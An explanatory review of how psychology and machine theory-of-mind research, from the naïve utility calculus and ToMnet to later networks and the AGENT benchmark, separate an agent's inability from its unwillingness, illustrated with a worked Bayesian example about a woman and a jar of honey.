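# How machine theory-of-mind models and language models tell inability from unwillingness

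## Why inability and unwillingness look the same from outside

Ruth makes toast and eats it with butter. A jar of honey stands on a shelf well above her head, and she leaves it there. A neighbour who sees this through the window might conclude that she doesn't like honey or that she can't reach it, and her behaviour supports both conclusions equally.

People answer questions like this all day, mostly without noticing. Psychologists count this skill as part of theory of mind, the ability to predict and explain behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. Computer scientists have tried to build the skill into machines, or to find out whether machines trained for other purposes have acquired it. They have trained neural networks on the movements of simulated agents, tested language models (systems trained to continue text) on short stories, combined language models with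 planning algorithms, and designed assistants that must work out both what a person can do and what the person wants. The distinction matters in practice because an assistant that mistakes Ruth's inability to reach the honey for a dislike of it will stop offering to fetch it.

At least five things could explain why the jar stayed on the shelf. Ruth may lack the competence to get it down, because she is short and unsteady on a chair. Competence, which some papers call capability, is what an agent would succeed in doing if it tried. She may lack the opportunity, because someone has locked the cupboard. Opportunity belongs to the situation, so a locked cupboard would stop anyone, however skilled or fond of honey. Cost is the effort, time or risk that an action demands of a particular agent, and fetching the stepladder from the cellar may be more effort than honey on toast is worth to her this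 morning. Her desire for honey, which papers more often call her preference, may be weak. Preference is how much an agent values an outcome, apart from the cost of reaching it. Finally, she may not know that there is honey in the jar. If she thinks it is empty, she will leave it there even if she loves honey and could easily lift it down.

The effort or inconvenience of an action is hard to classify as either inability or unwillingness. In everyday speech, people sometimes express it as "can't" ("I can't get away tonight") and sometimes as "won't". It also overlaps with skill, since one person may only have to stretch to reach a shelf that another has to climb to.

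### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, give the best-developed account of how people sort these reasons out. They propose that from early childhood people assume others choose the plan with the highest utility, where utility is the reward an agent expects minus the cost it expects to pay:

U = R − C

An agent pursues a plan only if the reward outweighs the cost. Because people misjudge their own options, the model adds noise by making the probability of choosing a plan proportional to exp(U/κ). When κ is small, the agent nearly always takes the best plan, and as κ grows, its choices become closer to random.

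Behaviour depends on the difference between reward and cost, and many pairs of values share the same difference. Suppose honey is worth 5 to Ruth and the climb has a cost of 6 for her, while honey is worth 1 to her brother and the climb has a cost of 2 for him. The climb then has a utility of −1 for both. If doing nothing has utility 0 and κ is 1, each of them leaves the jar about 73% of the time, though Ruth loves honey and her brother barely likes it. *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) points out the same ambiguity in completed actions, since a girl who jumps a wall for a cookie may love cookies or may find the wall easy to jump. Inability is the extreme case, in which the cost is so large that no reward would outweigh it. Ignorance adds to the ambiguity because agents act on the rewards and costs they expect, which may be far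 from the true ones.

Going from stated beliefs, desires and costs to the expected action is forward prediction. An observer who wants to explain an action has to run the model backwards, and Bayes' rule gives the recipe:

P(costs, rewards | action) ∝ P(action | costs, rewards) × P(costs, rewards)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave each hypothesis about the agent before seeing the action. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the action if a given hypothesis is true. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses sum to 1, is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the action. Researchers call this procedure inverse planning because the observer infers which goals, beliefs or costs would make the action a sensible plan. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026)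 hold that theory of mind must use one causal model both to predict actions and to explain them, and that this is what makes it a theory.

A refusal reveals more about what someone wants when the thing was easy to get. If Ruth ignores honey next to her plate, she can't want it much, but if she ignores honey on the top shelf, she could still want it almost any amount. Taking the honey reveals more when it is hard to reach, so climbing for it shows a lot about how much she likes it, while taking it from beside her plate shows little. If the neighbour already knows that Ruth adores honey, her leaving it on the shelf is good evidence that the climb was hard.

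Children reason in roughly this way. In the 2014 experiments, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds two puppets, Cookie Monster, who preferred cookies to crackers, and Grover, who liked both equally. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on a short box, and both took the cracker when the cookie was on a tall one. Neither tried to climb the tall box. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children named Cookie Monster, the one with a reason to climb. In a second version, where Grover had the strong preference, 13 of 16 gave the corresponding answer. The 2016 review also covers younger children. Two-year-olds watched one puppet work a toy on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. When both then refused to help with the toy, the toddlers judged the less skilled puppet nicer, apparently because helping would have taken it more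 effort. Four-year-olds could also infer ignorance. When two puppets had picked the same exotic fruit and one said "yuck", the children thought that puppet was the one that had never seen the fruit before. Adults have done a graded version of the task, with an astronaut crossing rough terrain.

The groups in the puppet experiments were small, and the experimenters always gave the children one of the two unknowns. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say they don't know whether children can infer costs and rewards together, as Ruth's neighbour must. The model also describes how people *think* others choose, and real people may choose differently. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people may read too much into a failure to help because they forget that the other person may have planned badly or faced higher costs than they themselves would have.

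### A worked example

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much the neighbour can infer. It considers only whether Ruth wants the honey and whether she can reach it. Suppose the two are independent and the neighbour gives each a prior of 0.5, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. If Ruth wants the honey and can reach it, she still fails to act with probability 0.1, because people get distracted. In the other three cases, she fails to act with probability 0.95.

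Ruth leaves the jar. The case in which she is willing and able contributes 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 to the probability of that event, and each of the other three cases contributes 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375, for a total of 0.7375. The probability that she wants honey is now (0.025 + 0.2375) / 0.7375, or about 0.36, and the same calculation gives the probability that she can reach it. The neighbour can almost rule out that Ruth is both willing and able, but wanting honey and being able to reach it are still equally probable.

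More of the same evidence won't help the neighbour tell the two explanations apart. If Ruth leaves the jar again the next morning, both figures fall to 0.34, and they can never fall below one third, no matter how many times the neighbour sees her leave it.

The answer to each question does now depend on the answer to the other. If a reliable friend mentions that Ruth loves honey, the probability that she can reach it drops from 0.36 to about 0.10, because that leaves inability as the explanation. If the friend had said instead that Ruth can reach it, the probability that she wants it would have dropped by the same amount. The priors matter as much as the observation. A neighbour who starts out 80% sure that Ruth likes honey, with reach still at 0.5, ends up at 0.69 for wanting and 0.22 for reach. He concludes that she probably couldn't reach the honey, while a neighbour with the opposite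 starting point would conclude from the same breakfast that she probably didn't want it.

Suppose that on the second morning Ruth reaches for the jar, gropes about and gives up. Let the probability of trying and failing be 0.6 if she is willing but unable, 0.05 if she is willing and able, and 0.01 if she is unwilling. Multiplying these by the probabilities of each case after the first morning, then rescaling, raises the probability that she is willing to about 0.97 and lowers the probability that she is able to about 0.02.

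The fumbling attempt settles whether Ruth is willing and able only because the probability that an unwilling Ruth would make such an attempt is set at 0.01. But an unwilling person can pretend to try. If an unwilling Ruth would fake such an attempt with probability 0.3, the same fumbling leaves the probability that she is willing at 0.50 and the probability that she is able at 0.25, close to the neighbour's original estimates.

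### Observations that break the tie

Like attempts, a change in how hard an action is can help an observer tell wanting from being able. Suppose that after the first morning somebody moves the jar to the counter, where Ruth could take it whether or not she can reach the top shelf. As before, she passes up honey within her reach with probability 0.1 if she wants it and 0.95 if she doesn't. If she takes the jar, the probability that she wants honey rises to 0.91, which suggests that the top shelf was the obstacle. If she still leaves it, that probability falls to 0.05, and the probability that she can reach the shelf rises to 0.48, close to its prior, because not wanting honey is enough to explain why she didn't take it the first morning.

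| What the neighbour has seen | Ruth wants honey | Ruth can reach the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She leaves the jar once | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| She leaves it a second time | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| She leaves it once, then tries and fails | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| She leaves it once, then takes it from the counter | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| She leaves it once, then ignores it on the counter | 0.05 | 0.48 |

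Even a well-chosen change in the effort a task takes doesn't fully separate inability from unwillingness. If Ruth takes honey from the counter, the shelf was in the way, but her behaviour doesn't show whether she couldn't reach it or just didn't want to make the effort. To find out, the neighbour would have to raise the reward and see whether she ever climbs.

A free choice between equally easy options is the clearest evidence of preference, because differences in effort can't explain it. In another of the 2014 experiments, a puppet called Ernie chose a banana over a watermelon slice when both lay on the short box, and the watermelon when the banana lay on the tall one. He took each fruit once, so a child who only counted choices would find no preference. Twelve of 16 children said he liked the banana better, matching his choice when both fruits were equally easy to reach. That choice shows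 which fruit Ernie prefers but not how strongly, and we can't infer anything about the tall box from it.

Children can also set up the informative situation themselves. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues asked 16 children to place two treats so as to find out whether a puppet could climb, and 14 correctly put the puppet's favourite on the tall box. With this placement, a good climber goes for the favourite and a poor one settles for the other treat. If the favourite were on the short box, both would take it, since it would be the treat they preferred and the easier one to reach. In another version, 12 of another 16 children correctly chose to send in the puppet whose favourite was hard to reach. This version also answers the concern that children just think treats belong in high places.

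### Why a fair test needs matched pairs

To test whether a machine draws these distinctions, we have to decide what counts as a right answer. The figure of 0.36 for Ruth is right only given the neighbour's priors, and another observer could have different ones. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, accept that such inferences have no ground-truth answer and score their systems by how closely the ratings track people's. Another option is to use a matched pair, two test items with the same outward choice that differ only in whether the agent could have chosen otherwise. In one story Ruth leaves honey that she could easily have taken, and in the other she leaves honey that is behind a locked door. On the figures above, the probability that she wants the honey is 0.10 in the first story and 0.50 in the second. Other priors would change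 both numbers, but as long as they leave open whether she wants the honey, the probability is always higher in the story with the locked door.

Scoring by pairs also exposes a system that reads every omission as dislike, because it gets half of the single items right but none of the pairs. The locked door, however, leaves the probability of wanting at 0.50, where it began, because it removes the evidence against desire without supplying any in favour. A test that marks "she wants it" as correct whenever something blocks the agent therefore rewards a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives right answers without the inference the test is meant to measure.

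Researchers studied this problem in animals and infants long before anyone tested language models on it. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues had a human stop handing food to chimpanzees, sometimes because he wouldn't and sometimes because he couldn't. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, describes three ways in which the experimenter was unwilling: he stared at the food, ate it himself, or teased the ape with it. For each of these, the researchers designed two "unable" versions in which the food and the experimenter's gaze moved in much the same way. To match the teasing, for instance, he clumsily dropped the food so that it rolled back to him, or tried in vain to push it through a hole that was too small. Without any training, the apes showed frustration with the unwilling human and left the testing station sooner, but were patient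 with the unable one. The actions within each group looked so varied that it's hard to find one visible cue that would sort them correctly. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues found that infants of 9, 12 and 18 months likewise grew more impatient with an adult who wouldn't hand over a toy than with one who couldn't, though six-month-olds showed no sign of this difference.

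Impatience is weaker evidence than an explicit answer about who can't climb. The design can still be used in written tests, along with one more precaution. Saying that the cupboard is locked adds the word "locked" to the story, and a system might react to the word alone. The Ernie experiment included a control for a similar problem. A child might have picked the banana merely because it was the fruit that changed places, so in the control condition the fruits moved as before but lay on the table beside the boxes, where height made no difference. Only 7 of 16 children then picked the banana's counterpart, which is about chance. The written equivalent is a story with a locked door unrelated to the honey.

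### What no amount of watching can settle

All of this assumes that if Ruth wants the honey and can get it, she usually will. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens when an observer can't assume that. It divides a person into two parts. The reward function R is how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Shelf heights and the length of Ruth's arms belong to the environment, which the observer knows perfectly, so ability here means only skill at turning wishes into plans.

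The observer also knows the whole policy, so further watching would add nothing. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. One such planner produces π whatever the reward is, which proves the claim. Everything Ruth will ever do in her kitchen is therefore compatible with her loving honey, hating it or not caring, given a suitable assumption about how well she plans. An assistant that picks one of these reward functions and acts on it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

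The usual remedy in such cases is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and found that absurd explanations were among the simplest. In one, Ruth values nothing and acts by fixed habit. In another, she values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and is therefore perfectly rational. Each needs a program hardly longer than one that generates the behaviour alone. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and the program about as long, so simplicity can't distinguish a Ruth who is good at getting honey from one who loathes it and is consistently terrible at avoiding it. These results hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture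 that the sensible account of a human being is *more* complex than the absurd ones, which they argue for but don't prove.

Behaviour alone doesn't rule out the absurd planners, even though no neighbour would consider them, so a model has to exclude them by assumption. The most common choice is to assume noisy rationality, the exp(U/κ) rule from earlier. This works when mistakes are random but fails when they are systematic. For example, if Ruth puts off buying a stepladder every week for a year, the rule leads to the conclusion that she doesn't want one. A finer approach, used by Owain Evans and colleagues, is to build particular biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness or giving too much weight to the present, and infer preferences and biases together.

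Armstrong and Mindermann call for normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because otherwise people wouldn't agree about each other as often as they do. The naïve utility calculus includes one. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour can be split into costs and rewards in several ways, but suppose that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and try other readings only when that one fails. To judge Ruth as people do, a machine needs these assumptions as well as the arithmetic of costs and rewards.

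Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob, holding a strong hand and deciding to call his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob rather than his money, and call in order to lose to him because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. The action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are opposite. If Alice were a program, anyone could inspect its code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. That would show which reward it has, provided the variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one.

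## Neural networks that learn to model other agents

The programmer supplies an inverse planner's assumptions about people. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to learn such assumptions from data instead. They trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the next actions of many simulated agents, so that it could learn what those agents had in common. Several groups have since built on ToMnet.

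The agents move through gridworlds, which are 11-by-11 mazes with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves one square or stays put. Stepping onto an object consumes it and ends the episode. ToMnet receives the whole layout and every move, but not the agent's rewards, its identity or the rule it acts by.

### How ToMnet works

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks. The character net receives an agent's past episodes, usually a handful from different mazes. It turns each episode τ into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

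e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ)

The result is an embedding, e_char, which is a numerical summary of what this agent is like. The mental state net takes e_char and the current episode so far, and outputs a second embedding, e_mental, which summarises what the agent is doing now. The prediction net takes both embeddings and the present state of the maze, and outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit.

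In the example of Ruth and her honey, ToMnet's character net would receive last week's breakfasts and its mental state net would receive this morning's. The prediction net would then output the probability that she takes the jar. None of the three nets outputs how much she likes honey or how hard the climb is for her. If ToMnet separates the two at all, it does so in its embeddings.

Training compares each prediction with what the agent actually did. For the next action a, the loss is

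L = −log P(a | maze, e_char, e_mental)

The loss is zero when the network gives the true action a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three networks together to reduce losses like this one, using two million batches of 16 examples in every experiment except the simplest.

To see why this can replace explicit inverse planning, consider how an inverse planner would make the same prediction. It would average over the kinds of agent k that it might be watching:

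P(next action | past) = Σ P(next action | k) × P(k | past)

Bayes' rule supplies the last term. If the prior matches how common each kind of agent is in the population, the resulting forecast has the lowest average loss possible from the same evidence. A network that gets its loss low enough must therefore come close to the planner's answers, even if nothing inside it corresponds to the terms on the right side of the equation. The trained weights act as the prior, and the character embedding acts as the posterior. The network also answers quickly because it did the heavy computation during training.

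Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on agents simple enough for them to calculate the correct Bayesian predictions. Each agent chose randomly among five actions according to its own fixed probabilities. A parameter α controlled how lopsided those probabilities were across a "species" of agents. If α applies to each action, the probability that an agent will repeat an action it has taken once is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), which is 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. ToMnet's predictions came close to the Bayesian ones. A network trained on one species made worse predictions about another because it applied the wrong prior, but a network trained on a mixture of the two could handle both.

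### Agents that pay more to walk

In the experiment closest to Ruth's case, the agents planned perfectly but differed in which objects they preferred and how heavily they were penalised for moving. Each agent got nearly all of its reward from one favourite object. Rabinowitz and colleagues set the penalty per move at 0.01 for most agents and 0.5 for the other 20%.

Suppose an agent's favourite object is worth 1 and lies ten steps away, while a worthless object lies two steps away. An ordinary agent nets 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 from the favourite and −0.02 from the other object, so it goes to the favourite. A high-cost agent with the same preferences nets 1 − 5 = −4 from the favourite and −1 from the worthless object, so it takes the worthless one, which ends the episode and stops the step penalties. The high-cost agent would walk at most two extra steps for a favourite worth 1, while an ordinary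 agent would walk up to a hundred, far more than the 31 that an episode allows.

Taking the nearest object is therefore ambiguous, since the agent may have found its favourite close by or may have been avoiding a walk. As a simplified example, suppose that ordinary agents always fetch their favourite, that high-cost agents always take the nearest object, and that each of the four objects is equally likely to be the favourite. An ordinary agent then takes the nearest object a quarter of the time. Since 80% of agents are ordinary and 20% are high-cost, the weights are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for an ordinary agent and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for a high-cost one, so the two explanations are equally probable. The probability that the object is the agent's favourite is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63. A long detour is unambiguous, because under these assumptions only an ordinary agent makes one.

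ToMnet's predictions followed this pattern. When an agent took a long path to an orange object in a single episode, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange in a new maze, wherever it started. When an agent took the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally consume something nearby. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare this to how children reason jointly about costs and rewards, although Jara-Ettinger and colleagues had left open whether children can infer the two together.

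The evidence for this is thin. It consists mainly of the two example predictions just described, with no accuracy figure over many agents and mazes. On the simplified calculation, a good observer should be about evenly split between green and the nearest object. The published maps show only the most probable object from each square, so they don't show whether ToMnet was evenly split.

The population also had only two walking costs, so a network could do well by sorting agents into those that go far for something and those that don't, without representing cost as a quantity. Testing agents with an intermediate cost of 0.1 would have helped to show whether the network was doing this. An agent with that cost should go eight extra steps, but not twelve, for a favourite worth 1, and the two-way sorting doesn't predict this. Rabinowitz and colleagues report no such test.

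"Machine Theory of Mind" also did not test whether ToMnet could predict what an agent with a high movement penalty would choose if that penalty were lowered. This would be the equivalent of moving Ruth's honey to the counter. Tracking these agents' preferences would have helped ToMnet somewhat during training, because an agent with a high penalty does reveal its favourite when two objects are about equally near. It is unknown whether ToMnet tracked them.

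### Agents that can't see what they want

Another experiment varied what agents could perceive and remember. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for successful behaviour so that it repeats that behaviour more often. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and another for then consuming its preferred object. Blind agents could not see the maze and received only their previous action and reward, which they could remember within an episode. Memoryless agents saw the 5-by-5 block of squares around them but could not remember what they had passed. Fully equipped agents had both this view and a memory.

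ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 others. It received no labels for an agent's type or how far the agent could see. It predicted from past behaviour alone that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, that memoryless agents would consume objects as they came across them, and that fully equipped agents would explore and seek the subgoal.

In this experiment, the loss for predicting which objects a test agent would consume was 0.36 with neither embedding, 0.30 with only the mental state net, 0.16 with only the character net and 0.14 with both. When Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the character embeddings with those of other agents, the full network's loss rose from 0.14 to 0.78. The character embedding clearly held information specific to the agent, but we can't tell from low losses alone whether it represented ability and preference separately.

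To find out what the embeddings contained, Rabinowitz and colleagues added an information bottleneck, which charges the network for whatever it stores about an agent. The character net now output a bell-shaped probability distribution q over embeddings instead of a single one. Training added a penalty for the distance between q and a fixed standard distribution p, the prior:

penalty = β × D_KL(q ‖ p)

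D_KL measures how far q departs from p, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Storing information about an agent therefore reduced the loss only if it improved the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Four of the embedding's eight numbers carried information. Two separated the three types of agent, and the other two separated the preferred objects. Without the bottleneck, the researchers had found it difficult to see any structure in the embedding.

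In the bottleneck, the memoryless agents also fell into two clusters, because some followed walls clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers hadn't known about this difference.

For blind agents, the two numbers that encoded preference correctly stayed at the prior. A blind agent that prefers orange can't steer towards it, so it moves the same way as one that prefers blue. Its behaviour is equally likely under all four preferences, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. The reward for eating its favourite object doesn't help it steer either, because eating the object ends the episode and the agent carries no memory into the next. An observer that treated consumption as preference would mistakenly infer that a blind agent liked blue if it happened to reach blue in three of four episodes.

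The locked door had the same effect in Ruth's case. The blind agents are slightly different because they lack information about where things are. They could walk to any object that walls didn't block.

The training objective also made this result easy to reach. The bottleneck penalises embeddings that depart from the prior, and knowing a blind agent's preference doesn't improve any prediction, so the loss is lowest when the embedding leaves preference out. The prior is only a default position in the embedding, not an explicit estimate that each object has a one-in-four chance of being the favourite. ToMnet never had to predict what the agent would choose if somebody described the room to it, which is what an assistant would want to know.

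The same method also handled ignorance in the form of false beliefs. In some episodes, the objects swapped places just as the agent reached the subgoal. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, it went back to where it had last seen its favourite object. ToMnet predicted this even though it received the true layout throughout. Its predictions were somewhat inaccurate, since distant swaps affected them more than they affected the agents' behaviour.

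### Whether the network learned a shortcut

The 120 test agents were new to ToMnet, but they differed from the training agents only in the random numbers that started their training. They had the same designs, the same tasks and the same four possible favourites. The random-agent experiment had already shown that predictions get worse when the species changes. ToMnet may therefore have learned only how particular simulated agents move, and nothing about desire or ability that would carry over to others.

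Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin describe their own version of ToMnet, ToMnet-N, in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They left out the module that processes an agent's history, to discourage shortcuts, and generated more varied mazes. ToMnet-N still predicted trajectories accurately, including in a false-belief test. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute this to pattern recognition, noting that about 10% of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios.

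The paper gives no scores and describes no test on which pattern recognition and inference would give different answers, so its conclusion is more an interpretation than a finding. A 2018 result also counts against its point about training data. Rabinowitz and colleagues retrained ToMnet on episodes with no swaps, and its predictions about false beliefs kept the same overall pattern. Whatever it had learned about the limits of an agent's sight carried over to a kind of event absent from its training. No comparable test exists for walking penalties.

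*AGENT* (2021), a set of video tests, provides better evidence for the objection, because ToMnet-G, a descendant of ToMnet, generalised well in only a few conditions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises the same suspicion about deep networks in general, citing earlier work by Aru and colleagues.

The amount of training data ToMnet needed has also drawn criticism. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) cite Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant learning that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a good reason to doubt that infants learn as ToMnet does, but it has less bearing on what ToMnet learned to compute, since a network could need millions of examples and still arrive at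 the right inference.

### Later networks

*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trait-ToM, a successor to ToMnet, and varied ability and preference together. ToMnet gives its prediction net a character embedding, based on the agent's past behaviour, as one more input. Trait-ToM instead uses another network to convert the embedding into weights for the prediction net, so each agent in effect gets its own prediction net.

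Nguyen and colleagues simulated actors that had to pick up a key and reach a door in their preferred colour. There were 32 types of actor, combining four colours, four fields of view and two ways of searching. Some actors wandered at random, while others guessed where an object was, went to look and guessed again. The training signal included the preferred colour but neither the search method nor the field of view. The generated weights still formed separate clusters for actors with different search methods and fields of view when plotted, so the network had picked up these differences in ability.

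The network could do this without separating ability from preference, because an actor with poor sight or a poor search method usually takes longer to reach the door but still heads for its own colour. Nguyen and colleagues say that both networks predicted preference well because past episodes showed it clearly. Unlike the high-cost agents of 2018, these actors don't settle for things they don't want.

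The more telling result comes from varying the order of training. Nguyen and colleagues either mixed all the types together or presented them one after another, never returning to an earlier type. The table shows how accurately each network predicted whether a guessing actor was finding, approaching or picking up an object.

| How the actors arrived in training | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
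| All types mixed | 75.9% | 82.1% |
| One type at a time, guessing actors first | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| One type at a time, random wanderers first | 46.6% | 54.6% |

Accuracy fell by 22 to 29 points even though the actors were the same in every row, and Trait-ToM's design recovered only part of the loss. An inverse planner with a fixed model of the actors wouldn't have this problem, because its assumptions don't depend on which actor it observed last. A household robot that spent a month with one person would learn in roughly the second or third way.

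*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compared a trained network, BDIBottleneck, with an inverse planner that assumes noisy rationality. Both inferred an agent's goal from part or all of its route. On agents new to both, the network was right 36.1% of the time after half the route and the planner 40.4%. The planner reached 71.3% with 90% of the route, while the network reached only 56.9% with the whole route. The comparison favours the planner because its movement rule closely matches the one that generated the routes. When that rule is known, a network trained without it doesn't yet match a planner that uses it, at least on this task. The figures concern only goals, and separating goals from costs or abilities is harder.

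Much other recent work in this line studies beliefs, intentions and teamwork. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts ToMnet's three parts to teams of agents. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) tests whether a network that has learned to track what one agent believes can then track beliefs about beliefs. The network answered between 56% and 79% of these second-order questions correctly, while guessing among the three possible answers would get 33%.

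Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a network to recognise a partner's intentions in the cooking game Overcooked, such as fetching an onion. Their system then picks whichever of several strategies suits that partner. It has no separate estimate of what the partner can do, so it would not distinguish a partner that never fetches onions because it is unable to carry them from one that never fetches them because it prefers another job.

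Recent work that estimates ability tends to hold preference fixed. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) assumes that both agents share a known goal and that only the partner's capabilities are hidden. This removes the ambiguity, as the friend did by telling the neighbour that Ruth loves honey. However, the method could mistake a partner with other priorities for an incapable one.

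*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) also uses the behaviour of someone working alongside the agent as evidence. Its method treats each possible set of abilities as a hypothesis and scores it by how well it predicts what both of them do. It then combines the scores with a prior to form a belief about what the agent can do. When exact scoring would take too long, trained networks estimate the scores, which speeds up the Bayesian calculation without replacing it. The companion's actions can be very informative. If Ruth's brother gets up unprompted and hands her the honey, the neighbour learns something about her reach that he couldn't have learned from watching her sit still. He also learns that she probably wants the honey, but the method doesn't use that second inference, because its hypotheses differ only in what the agent can do.

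## Video tests drawn from infant psychology

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on agents much like the ones it had trained on. Two benchmarks from 2021, *AGENT* and Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues' *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, require models to generalize further from their training. Both adapt experiments on babies.

Babies can't say what they think someone wants, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant sees the same kind of event several times and then either a sensible continuation or an odd one. Infants tend to look longer at the odd one. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then swapped places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right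 for the ball, even though the reach to the left was more like what they had seen before. They apparently expected the hand to reach for the ball again.

Tests for machines measure prediction error instead of looking time. The model receives the familiarisation videos, predicts what the agent will do in the test video, and gets a surprise score that rises with the prediction error. It passes a pair of test videos if the odd one gets the higher score, so random guessing scores 50% on average. Both benchmarks leave odd endings out of their training sets, so a model can't learn to spot them from examples.

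### Four scenarios in AGENT

AGENT consists of 8,400 short 3D animations in which a simple shape moves among walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. Its goal-preference trials follow Woodward's design. In the action-efficiency trials, an agent that has been jumping over a wall should stop jumping once the wall is gone.

The unobserved-constraints trials reverse this reasoning. A screen hides the middle of an agent's route to an object. The agent jumps, passes behind the screen in mid-air, lands on the far side and reaches the object. Then the screen falls. In the expected ending, it reveals a wall tall enough to justify the jump. In the surprising ending, it reveals empty space, so the jump was unnecessary. A model could pass by treating empty space as odd, so another version reveals a wall in both endings, but in the surprising one the wall is low or has a doorway.

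The cost-reward trials come closest to separating inability from unwillingness. Four familiarisation videos show an agent with one object at a time:

1. The agent climbs over a wall of medium height to reach object A.
2. The wall in front of A is now as high as walls get, and the agent gives up.
3. The agent climbs over a low wall to reach object B.
4. The wall in front of B is now of medium height, and the agent gives up.

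The test video shows both objects together for the first time, with either no obstacles or equal ones. The agent goes to A in the expected ending and to B in the surprising one.

The agent has reached each object once and given up on each once, so a model that counted every refusal as dislike would find no preference. The wall heights show that the agent prefers A. It gave up on B at a wall as high as one it had climbed for A, so it was able to reach B but didn't want it enough. Suppose the agent values A at 5 and B at 2, and climbing the low, medium and highest walls takes 1, 3 and 6 units of effort. Subtracting effort from value gives 2 for A behind the medium wall and −1 behind the highest, and 1 for B behind the low wall and −1 behind the medium one. These values reproduce all four videos, but they don't show whether the agent gave up on A because it couldn't climb the highest wall or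 because the climb was too much trouble. The test doesn't depend on which.

### How the two models scored

The researchers compared a neural network with an inverse planner. The network, ToMnet-G, keeps ToMnet's overall design but represents each scene as a graph, with a node for every object and obstacle, and outputs the path it predicts. The planner, BIPaCK (short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), rebuilds the scene in a physics engine. It considers many hypotheses about how much the agent values each object and how much its movements cost, and for each hypothesis a planning algorithm finds the path with the best balance of reward and cost. The likelihood of the path that the agent actually took is

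P(path | hypothesis) = exp(−β × D)

where D is the distance between the actual path and the planned one. With β set at 0.2, a hypothesis loses credibility as its planned path moves away from the real one. The familiarisation videos update the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, and the surprise score is the average distance between the predicted paths and the path in the test video.

Three hundred adults rated how surprising the endings were in a sample of 240 test videos, as a check that the endings surprised people too. The surprising ending always received the higher average rating across ten raters per video. The first row of the table gives the accuracy of a single rater. The other rows give model scores after training on every type of trial, after training without the type being tested, and after training without the whole scenario.

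| Percentage of pairs ranked correctly | Goal preference | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| ToMnet-G, full training | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| BIPaCK, full training | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
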